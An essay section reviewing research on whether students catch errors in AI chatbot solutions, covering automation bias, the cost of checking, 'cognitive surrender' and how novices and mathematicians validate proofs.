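Deutsch and Oca's students only had to judge whether solutions were correct. The people in the statistics study had to look for errors while also learning a subject and finishing a set of problems. They knew the chatbot might have problems because the researchers had asked them to report any they noticed. Such a general request therefore seems to be much less effective than a yes-or-no question about a particular solution. But none of these studies tested both instructions on the same solutions, so we don't know how much of the gap in error detection is due to the task.

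The learners who could earn a bonus caught fewer errors than the engineering students, so incentives don't explain the difference in any simple way. Perhaps the learners offered a bonus valued it less than finishing sooner, or perhaps they would have checked more if they had known how. An experiment that varied only the bonus could distinguish between these explanations.

There is better evidence that the kind of error matters. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up to the statistics study, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) made the chatbot less wordy. Learners became better at detecting faulty logic, although they did not consult other resources more often. This suggests that some of them could recognize faulty logic when there was less text around it.

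Students may also find errors in feedback harder to notice when the errors are in their favor. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics courses, cites 2023 research in which students had more trouble detecting feedback that called their wrong answers correct, and were harmed by it. Students have a reason to object when a chatbot calls a correct answer wrong, as it did for the Olympiad student with the unusual axes, but they can go on to the next problem when it calls a wrong answer correct. The Olympiad study had too few errors of each type to test this.

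Prior knowledge has the most consistent support as a protection against missing errors. It helped the pupils who met the robot, and in the statistics study people who knew less lost more accuracy. One reason, according to Li in the press release, is that some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may not notice a conflict, or may reject a correct answer because of a misconception.

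But general ability in the subject is not enough. Students who enter a physics Olympiad are presumably more interested in physics than most, yet few of them commented on the errors. Their problems were hard and took several steps, so many of them may not have had a reliable solution of their own to compare with the AI's. Catching errors probably depends on being able to solve the specific problem. All this evidence comes from comparing people who already differed in knowledge. No study taught the material to a randomly chosen group first and then tested who caught more errors, so Li's suggestion that teachers introduce a chatbot only after students have learned the basics is plausible but untested.

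Li and colleagues wrote their errors in advance, whereas the other studies used errors from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and an unspecified version of ChatGPT. The errors that newer models still make may be harder to spot, but we can't tell by comparing these studies, because their tasks also differed.

### When every piece of feedback contains an error

A student who misses an error may learn something false, or may only lose a mark. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in AI feedback affect learning. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve mathematics problems on three topics. One group received AI feedback that was always correct. In the second group, half of the feedback contained errors, and in the third, all of it did. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after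 each lesson, and the researchers measured learning by how much their scores improved.

The learners with correct feedback improved more than those without feedback. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with 274 people, in which learners with ChatGPT's hints gained 17% and those without help gained 1.85%.

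Surprisingly, learners whose feedback always contained errors also improved more than those without feedback, though they spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. Learners with errors in half of their feedback showed no significant improvement. Learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing inaccurate feedback.

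Steinbach and colleagues' experiment gives no firm answer about whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, because their published summary contradicts itself. They write that the always-wrong group rated its feedback as more useful than the other two groups rated theirs, but a few sentences later they write that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the inaccuracies, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about the mathematics. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) relate the result to research on erroneous examples, in which students learn by finding and correcting a planted mistake. In their view, the effect of an error depends on what the learner does with it.

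Feedback that is always wrong also gives itself away. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner has a 15% chance of noticing any given error, as in the statistics study, and that each error is a fresh chance. The probability of noticing at least one error among n is then

1 − 0.85ⁿ

If a learner has a 15% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 15% with one error, 62% with six, and 86% with twelve. A learner who has noticed one error will probably read the rest with more suspicion, which raises the chance of noticing the next.

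Suspicion also works better when all the feedback is wrong, because a learner who rejects everything is then right every time. When half of the feedback is wrong, rejecting everything discards the correct half too. The learner has to judge each piece separately, and each correct piece gives them a reason to trust the next one.

The data do not establish this explanation. Steinbach and colleagues measured time and confusion but did not vary them independently, so we cannot tell whether the extra effort caused the improvement. Finding a significant improvement in one group and a non-significant one in another also does not show that the two groups differ. The "wrong" feedback contained errors, but some of it may also have included enough correct mathematics to help.

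Students today are more likely to use a chatbot that gets one routine problem in twenty wrong than one that gets half of them wrong, but the experiment didn't test a chatbot with the lower error rate. If the reasoning above holds, students would be less likely to discover that this chatbot makes mistakes, but they would also receive far more correct help, so the net effect on learning could be positive or negative.

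The experiment and the statistics study measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. In the statistics study, Li and colleagues found that errors cut accuracy on practice problems by more than half. Participants had the chatbot open while they solved the problems, so a wrong statement could go straight into an answer. Steinbach and colleagues compared scores from before and after the lessons, which gave learners time to work out what was wrong. Li and colleagues also conclude that undetected errors harmed learning and self-efficacy, which is a person's belief that they can do a task.

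### The chatbot's own mistakes in a high-school trial

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a much larger trial at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. (It was later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.) Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then sat an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

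Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others used GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Compared with students who had no AI, those with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam.

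GPT Base might have harmed learning by teaching students its mistakes, or by doing the work they needed to do themselves. GPT Tutor avoided both problems, so comparing the two chatbots cannot separate their effects. Bastani and colleagues therefore measured how often GPT Base was wrong by sending it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the correct answer 51% of the time, made logical errors 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time (the figures are rounded).

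The chatbot's error rate varied greatly from problem to problem. If students were learning its mistakes, those with GPT Base should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions it often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues tested this with a regression, a statistical model that relates scores to several factors at once. The results imply the following differences from students without AI, where a perfect score is 1.

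| GPT Base's answers to the practice problem | Difference in practice score | Difference in exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| Always a logical error | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Always an arithmetic error | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since arithmetic errors were uncommon overall. According to the regression, GPT Base's advantage during practice disappeared on problems where it made logical errors about four times out of five. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), an account of the trial that includes an interview with one of its researchers, describes students copying flawed answers onto their practice sheets without fully understanding the material.

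The errors had no clear effect on exam scores. The estimate for logical errors was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate for arithmetic errors was larger but not significant at the 5% level. Bastani and colleagues conclude that exam scores were lower mainly because students used GPT Base as a "crutch". This makes sense if students copied answers without working through them, since a student who copies a faulty method without reading it can lose marks in practice without learning the method.

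The errors could explain more of the exam loss than this conclusion suggests. At GPT Base's average error rates, the regression implies a loss of about 0.055. Roughly 0.020 of that comes from the errors, and 0.035 would remain even if the chatbot were always right. Neither part is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for logical errors alone is so uncertain that they could explain most of the loss or none of it.

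Current models would answer far more of these problems correctly, which would remove most of the harm to practice scores. More reliable answers would not help students who copy instead of practicing, and might even encourage them to copy more. The trial covered one school and one subject, at a time when chatbots were new to most students. In surveys after the sessions, students with GPT Base did not realize that they had learned less or done worse on the exam than students without AI.

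## Why students do not check: trust, effort and automation bias

A student who accepts a wrong solution has either not checked it or checked it and missed the error. Suppose a student checks a share k of the incorrect solutions, misses the error in a share m of those, and accepts everything left unchecked. Then

false acceptance rate = (1 − k) + k × m

In Li and colleagues' statistics study, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. A student who checked every answer but missed 85% of the errors would have the same reporting rate as one who checked only 15% of the answers and caught every error in them. Persuading students to check more would help only the second student.

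### Automation bias in aviation and medicine

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who use software that recommends treatments or warns of mistakes. They distinguish commission errors, which means following wrong advice, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, from omission errors, such as when a pilot overlooks a real fault because no alarm went off.

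Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, and one prescription on each patient's list was unsafe. For some patients the software gave a correct alert, for some it gave none, and for the rest it missed the unsafe prescription and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and should always be double-checked in the on-screen drug reference.

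| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe prescription (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Students whose alert system was wrong missed far more unsafe prescriptions than students who had no alert system. They presumably took the lack of a warning to mean that the prescription was safe.

Psychologists have three main explanations for such results: people want to save effort, they consider the aid more competent than themselves, or other tasks take up their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, treats attention as central. It concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that both experts and beginners make omission and commission errors. But when Lyell and colleagues interrupted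 students in the middle of a prescription, the students made about as many of these errors as they did without the interruption. Competing tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation, although one interruption distracts less than flying a plane.

Even specialists seem to defer to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

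Much of this applies to students reading a chatbot's proof. They also want to save effort, and often have good reason to think the chatbot is more able than they are. Most of their errors will be commission errors, because the chatbot supplies the argument. Omission errors can occur when students ask a chatbot to check their own proofs and treat a lack of objections as approval. Divided attention probably matters less, since students can usually read a proof without doing anything else at the same time.

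Students in Lyell and colleagues' study could settle a doubt by looking up a drug, but a student who doubts a line of a proof usually has to work out whether it follows.

### The cost of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. People can engage by solving the task themselves or by checking the AI's answer. In this account, they accept the answer if neither seems worth the effort.

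Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 online crowd workers in all, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted in the maze or written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. The mazes came in three sizes, and the largest took considerable effort to solve by eye.

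| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no route shown | Rose |
| Highlighted route added | Fell in hard mazes, no clear change in easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Fell in medium and hard mazes |
| Route turned blue after crossing a wall, hard mazes | Fell to 0% (15 participants) |
| Bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct answer, hard mazes | Fell |

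Written directions were no better than no explanation. They contained the same information as the highlighted route, but participants had to trace them through the maze step by step. In the bonus experiment, highlighting the route had more than twice the estimated effect of raising the bonus fiftyfold. The last experiment measured how much participants would pay for an easier check. On average, they valued the highlighted route at about 19 credits more than the written one, in a task where a correct answer without any route earned 100.

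These results fit the account, but they are only indirect evidence that people decided whether to check, because Vasconcelos and colleagues inferred the decision from the final answers. A highlighted route might have led more people to check (raising k in the formula above) or helped those who were checking anyway to see the wall (lowering m). The bonus is better evidence that people chose whether to check, because it left the maze and the route unchanged, though people with more at stake may also have checked more carefully.

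Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether people defer to automated advice more often when it is harder to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which they did. Lyell and colleagues found no such effect when they gave students 17 pieces of information about a patient and the prescriptions instead of six.

### Why a long proof is expensive to check

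A simple inequality captures the main idea of the cost-benefit account. Checking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the solution is wrong, q the chance that the check would find the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong solution, and C the cost of the check. (This leaves out the risk of rejecting a correct solution.) Suppose a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, a check finds half of the errors, and accepting an error costs the student the equivalent of an hour's work. The check is then worth at most 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes. Careful reading of a two-page proof takes much longer than that. If the chatbot is wrong only one time in a hundred, the check is worth 18 seconds.

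The chance that a check will catch an error (q) matters as much as the error rate. A student who expects to miss the error anyway has little reason to look for it. Weak students may therefore check less than strong ones, even if they care just as much about being right.

A written proof is more like the list of directions than the highlighted route, because the reader has to connect each line with the problem and with earlier lines, and nothing marks where the argument breaks down. In the circular lattice proof, repairing the gap required most of the work of proving the theorem. Checking such a proof can take nearly as much work as writing one.

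This isn't true of every proof. Finding a clever substitution might take a student days, while confirming that it works takes ten minutes. Checking then saves a lot of effort compared with solving the problem alone, as the highlighted route did in the largest mazes. However, the crowd workers needed no special knowledge to see that a route crossed a wall, whereas a student benefits from a quick check only if they know enough to carry it out.

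If the account is right, students are likely to check most often when a quick test exists, such as substituting a numerical answer back into an equation, and least often when the only test is to read the whole argument. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test mathematical problems, and they note that their results may not extend to tasks with open-ended answers.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

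In the maze, an explanation helped because it exposed the error. An explanation that doesn't expose the error can have the opposite effect. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants had learned that effective praise names something specific the student did and connects it to effort. The researchers selected GPT-4 verdicts so that 80% were correct. Depending on the condition, participants saw no AI verdict, the verdict alone, or the verdict with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both.

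When GPT-4 was wrong, people judging without its help were wrong 53% of the time, averaged over the two groups. With its verdict alone, people were wrong 71% of the time, and with written reasons, 77%. Highlighted phrases made no significant difference.

Written reasons also made people reject correct verdicts less often, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. So the reasons seem to have made participants more willing to accept both correct and incorrect verdicts from the AI, without helping them tell the two apart.

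Saving effort doesn't explain this result well, because participants spent longer on each case when the verdict came with reasons (10 to 12 seconds) than when they saw only the verdict (about 6 or 7 seconds). They apparently read the reasons and found them persuasive. A worked solution consists almost entirely of reasons, so students may be persuaded by it in the same way. But judging praise leaves more room for opinion than judging a proof, and the participants were not trying to learn the subject from the AI.

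### How physics students used ChatGPT in 2023

In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 39 university students, mostly in physics, engineering and related subjects, half an hour to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad. Of the 39, 27 could use ChatGPT as they liked, with GPT-3.5, the model behind its free version at the time, and 12 could use a search engine. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve if students simply pasted them in.

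Students in the ChatGPT group copied and pasted 42% of their queries, compared with 4% in the search group. Search users mostly looked for formulas or broke the problem into parts. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of final answers came from the chatbot's output. The ChatGPT group averaged 1.0 out of 12 points, compared with 1.8 for the search group, and 12 of the 27 students in the ChatGPT group scored zero.

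In the study by Krupp and colleagues, students could rate each ChatGPT response as good, neutral or bad. They rated 47% as good, while physicists judged only about 22% to be correct. Students accepted 57% of the incorrect responses and 91% of the correct ones. These acceptance rates probably exclude neutral ratings, because otherwise students would have rated about 64% of all responses as good, not 47%.

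Taken at face value, the rates give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.8. The students could somewhat distinguish correct from incorrect responses, but they accepted responses too readily given that the chatbot was wrong most of the time. Some of the interviews support this reading. One student reported giving ChatGPT more of the work as time ran out, and another described being "dazzled by the quantity" of detail. A third said of the problems, "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it."

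The comparison between the groups is weak because all the ChatGPT users took part in person, most of the search users took part online, and both groups scored close to zero. Students who paste problems of this kind into a current model would usually get a correct answer, but the experiment still shows what students did when the chatbot was usually wrong.

More recent evidence on students' habits is mainly self-reported. Ibitoye and Popoola (2026), in *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*, surveyed 225 students, most of them in computing, between February and April 2026. When students were asked which strategy worked best for them, 46 of the 111 mentions were of giving the model detailed context and 16 were of verification. Some of those 16 may not involve checking the AI, since one student described using it to check their own answers. The question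 was also about getting useful results, so students who check routinely may not have thought to mention it.

In the same survey, 84% of respondents said they had received incorrect or misleading answers, and 35% agreed that they sometimes copied or relied on output without fully understanding it. Both percentages fit a group of 31 respondents better than the 166 who reportedly answered these questions. Receiving wrong answers evidently doesn't lead every student to examine the output they use.

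### "Cognitive surrender"

The largest recent experiments on unchecked AI answers used short puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

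Their puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

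In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. Those with access to the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

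Participants followed the assistant's wrong answers 80% of the time, but it didn't necessarily cause all those mistakes. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own, and some participants may have thought about the question and agreed. Access to wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, and participants consulted the assistant on 53% of the questions it got wrong. If it affected only the questions on which they consulted it, it turned a correct answer into a wrong one in about 27% of consultations. This effect is large, but much smaller than the 80% suggests. Shaw and Nave also inferred the lack of scrutiny from the answers and didn't observe whether participants checked.

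The assistant also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, and did not fall significantly among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers. This could discourage checking, because people usually check when they feel unsure.

In a further experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how often people followed wrong advice. In another, with 450 online participants, incentives and feedback had a clearer effect. One group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

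| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20% | 42% |
| Correct advice rejected | 12% | 8% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The d′ values come from the pooled percentages. Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected more wrong advice and less correct advice, so they became better at telling the two apart, but they still followed 58% of the wrong advice. Participants evidently could find more of the errors than they did without encouragement. Shaw and Nave changed the bonus and the feedback together, so we don't know which one mattered. The feedback may have taught people that the assistant was often wrong, and the bonus may have given them a reason to care. Students seldom get such feedback on each problem, although grades may provide some of the incentive.

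In the first experiment, people who reported more trust in AI consulted the assistant more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer of them. These are correlations, and trust may partly reflect how hard people find such puzzles without help.

### When errors become rare

As models improve, students will meet fewer errors, but they may catch a smaller share of them. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags, people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner and require stronger evidence before they report a target.

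The second tendency can be sensible, because the best threshold under Peh and colleagues' rule depends on the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, Mira, the invented student with a d′ of 1.35, would do best with the following false acceptance rates.

| Share of solutions that are wrong | Mira's best false acceptance rate | Wrong solutions accepted per 1,000 |
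|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 125 |
| 10% | 83% | 83 |
| 1% | 99.7% | 10 |

Her ability to judge proofs is the same in every row. She misses a much larger share of the errors when they are rare, because most of the solutions that look suspicious to her are correct. But she still accepts fewer wrong solutions in total, so a higher false acceptance rate with a better chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that students are worse off.

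Research on older automation has similar findings. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at once near the end of a shift.

But this is indirect evidence about AI solutions. Steinbach and colleagues varied the share of wrong feedback, but they compared only 0%, 50% and 100% and looked mainly at learning. A direct test would give students the same flawed proofs among many or few correct ones and compare how many flawed proofs they caught, but no such experiment seems to have been published. The effect might also be weaker for proofs than for X-ray images, since a student who reads a proof to understand it may notice a gap without looking for one.

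### When accepting an answer unchecked is reasonable

Some researchers object to treating every unchecked answer as a failure. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is usually better than oneself can give the best results. In the tutoring experiment, for example, trained tutors resisted GPT-4's wrong verdicts more often than the online participants did, but they also overrode more of its correct ones. The tutors scored 71% overall, compared with 75% for the online participants. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the case would have scored 80%.

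The same reasoning applies to much of what students do. A student who needs a standard integral for an engineering calculation can reasonably take it from a reliable tool, as earlier students took it from a printed table. Checking everything would take time away from harder parts of the work.

One weakness of this argument is that reliability varies between problems. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong much more often on the hardest problems of a course. A student who relies on the average will check too little on those problems, which also take the most effort to check.

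The argument fails more seriously when the student's aim is to learn. The inequality above counts only the benefit of catching an error. In a course, working through a solution can be valuable even if the solution turns out to be correct, because the student practices deciding whether one line follows from another. If V is the value of that practice, the condition becomes

p × q × L + V > C

As chatbots improve, p and the first term approach zero, but V remains, because a student who submits a flawless proof without reading it may have learned nothing.

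Researchers who study how students seek help make a similar distinction. Ibitoye and Popoola explain that instrumental help-seeking means asking for just enough support to continue reasoning on one's own, while executive help-seeking means handing over both the task and the thinking. A student who asks why a theorem needs a closed interval is seeking instrumental help, while one who asks for the finished proof and copies it is seeking executive help. Instrumental help supports learning, but executive help can undermine it even if every answer is correct.

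Students may also leave V out of their calculation because they don't notice they are learning less, as happened in Bastani and colleagues' trial. They see the time saved immediately but find out what they failed to learn only later, if at all.

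## Why students who check still miss errors

Some students read an AI's solution carefully, look for mistakes and still accept a wrong answer. Mathematics educators studied this problem in human-written proofs well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Their results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from reading proofs, whoever wrote them.

### What checking a proof involves

Take the theorem that for every positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, analyzed the following argument for it, which a student had handed in on a take-home test (the wording is slightly changed):

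1. Take a positive integer n, and suppose n² is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m for some positive integer m.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This is 3m times 3m, so m is a multiple of 3.

To check the argument, a reader first needs to know exactly what it must prove. It should start by assuming that n² is a multiple of 3 and end by concluding that n is too. Selden and Selden call this beginning and end the proof framework. A reader can write it down without knowing what all the mathematical terms mean.

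The reader then has to find a reason for each line. Mathematics educators call this reason a warrant, and authors often leave it out because they expect readers to supply it. The warrant for line 3 is ordinary algebra. Line 2 has no such warrant, because the definition of a multiple gives n² = 3m, not n = 3m. Getting from line 1 to line 2 requires the very theorem being proved.

The reader also has to test whether the warrant holds and whether the argument is allowed to use it. As with the circular lattice proof, trying examples won't expose the problem, because the theorem is true. Replacing 3 with 4 and redoing the algebra is more useful. The argument reads just as well, but the statement is now false, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. A valid proof must use a property that 3 has and 4 lacks, and this argument uses none.

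Finally, the whole argument has to prove the stated theorem. The claim about m at the end of line 4 is false when n = 3 and m = 1. The student probably meant n². With that correction, lines 2 to 4 show that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too. This is the converse of the theorem, a different statement. Someone who checks only the calculations in line 3 will find nothing wrong.

A correct proof is not much longer. If n is not a multiple of 3, it equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some whole number k. Its square is then 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 or 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Both are one more than a multiple of 3, so n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is.

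### How students judged proofs that people wrote

Selden and Selden gave eight US undergraduates four arguments: the converse argument, a version of the correct proof, and two other invalid arguments. The students were majoring in mathematics or mathematics teaching and had just begun a proof-writing course. Each spent about an hour thinking aloud with an interviewer, who was also their instructor. They read the arguments one at a time and then went through all four again. The interviewer asked questions and explained conventions but never told them which arguments were valid.

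Only 46% of the students' first judgments were correct, which Selden and Selden compare to guessing, but 81% of their final judgments were correct. The improvement looks different when "unsure" answers are counted separately.

| | First judgments | Final judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Correct proof rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid argument rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Invalid argument accepted | 8 | 6 |
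| Unsure | 9 | 0 |

Most of the gain came from undecided students reaching a verdict, which the interviewer required them to do at the end. The number of invalid arguments they accepted fell only from eight to six. At both stages, every wrong verdict was an acceptance of an invalid argument.

The students improved most on the converse argument. Two rejected it at first and seven at the end. One of the seven had initially called it a proof. After several questions from the interviewer and half a minute of silence, she realized that it reached a conclusion about m but none about n. The questions may have worked as hints, and no comparison group reread the arguments without them, so we can't tell how much rereading itself helped.

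Spending a long time on an argument did not ensure that students found its errors. One student spent 15 minutes on an argument with four errors in a single line, then accepted everything except its notation. Students mostly noticed local faults, such as the equation n² = 9n². Only two said that one of the arguments proved the converse of the theorem, and they were also the only two who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview.

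Many students judged an argument by whether it made sense to them. One rejected an argument because "I don't understand the reasoning" and accepted the converse argument as "the easiest for me to understand". A fluent explanation can seem to make sense whether or not it proves anything. Yet the students said they read slowly, repeatedly and step by step, so a student's claim to have checked a proof is weak evidence of how well they checked it.

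Students can correctly reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which Alcock and Weber showed 13 mathematics majors a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate reason. Researchers who measured only the false acceptance rate would count all six as having caught the error.

Students can understand that a proof needs more than a few examples and still be unable to reliably tell a valid deduction from an invalid one. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock cite research by Weber in which few successful undergraduates accepted examples as proof, but many accepted invalid deductions.

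### What mathematicians do differently

Inglis and Alcock compared 18 first-year students with 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Participants read six arguments on a screen, including the four from the interviews, while hidden cameras recorded their eye movements. The researcher left the room after a practice proof, so nobody prompted them to reconsider.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
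|---|---|---|
| Proof of the converse | 0 | 11 |
| Confused argument about odd and even numbers | 0 | 9 |
| Argument about primes with one false line | 0 | 8 |
| Correct proof by cases | 7 | 11 |
| Argument with a missing step | 5 | 4 |
| Calculus argument using a limit | 6 | 11 |

The first three arguments contain clear mistakes. Students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments (52%) and accepted the correct proof by cases 61% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2, so the students could barely tell valid proofs from invalid ones. This estimate is rough because it uses only one correct proof, but it is far below the 2.2 for engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's survey, who judged multiple-choice answers and could compare the AI's answer with their own.

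The mathematicians disagreed about the other three arguments. Some objected to the style of the proof by cases, and others thought the calculus argument left too much unstated. The argument with a missing step goes from n × n = 3x directly to the conclusion that 3 divides n. A reader can fill in the step by knowing that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, but whether the proof should state this depends on the reader's standards. Weber also found some disagreement among eight mathematicians about two of the four interview arguments. An experiment that includes such borderline proofs may therefore mark a student wrong for a defensible judgment.

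The students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in total reading time. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. As a result, formulas took up 55% of the students' reading time and 45% of the mathematicians'. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly between neighboring lines.

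The argument about primes illustrates why this might matter. It is a flawed proof of a true theorem, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes. Multiplying them together and adding 4 gives a number that also leaves a remainder of 1. The argument then relies on the claim that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that does too. This is false, because 9 leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, does not. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument.

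Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of this argument looked back at the previous line and then returned, which might mean they were searching for a warrant. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on lines that needed a warrant than on lines that did not, and students did it 5.0 more times. However, six lines needed a warrant and only two did not, so some of the gap between the groups would arise just because mathematicians moved back and forth more overall.

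Students also looked back more on the lines that needed a warrant. They may have noticed that a reason was missing and put less effort into finding it, which is why Inglis and Alcock suggest training students to explain each step to themselves. But eye movements only show where people looked, and a student who looks back at a line may be searching for a reason or may have lost track of the argument.

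### When a chatbot wrote the solution

The interviewed students mostly noticed bad notation and faulty calculations. A chatbot's proof may contain few of these errors and still misapply a theorem or leave out the essential step, as earlier examples showed. Its errors may therefore more often be the kind that students tend to miss. None of the studies discussed here tested this directly by asking the same students to judge invalid proofs by both people and chatbots.

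Some students think AI errors are easy to spot. For *Gen AI in Proof-Based Math Courses*, Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas (2025) collected 19 survey responses from 17 students in three online courses that allowed Microsoft Copilot. One student thought the AI's errors were unlike a person's and "very obvious to spot". When classmates ran a faulty proof through the AI again, new errors appeared, and the student compared the work to "debugging code". But students can only report the errors they noticed, and Klawa and colleagues did not test how many they missed.

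Trainee mathematics teachers had difficulty finding the exact mistake even in school-level algebra. In *Students' mathematical justification abilities in analyzing ChatGPT's answers* (2025), Sutrisno AB, Pratama and colleagues asked 13 trainees in Indonesia to solve two problems on linear equations with ChatGPT in April 2024. The trainees then had to say whether its answers were correct and locate any errors. Five did not analyze the answers, and several only submitted their own solutions. Of the eight who did analyze them, several recognized a wrong answer but could not say where it went wrong. One concluded that an answer was incorrect because ChatGPT had used a different method. Each trainee received different answers from ChatGPT, so the results don't give a meaningful false acceptance rate.

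Knowing the subject seems to help students see a difference between good and bad AI explanations. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) surveyed 102 first- and second-year students in Germany early in 2023. For each of three questions, students rated four explanations from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 had written three, all wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written a correct one. All four were labelled "ChatGPT".

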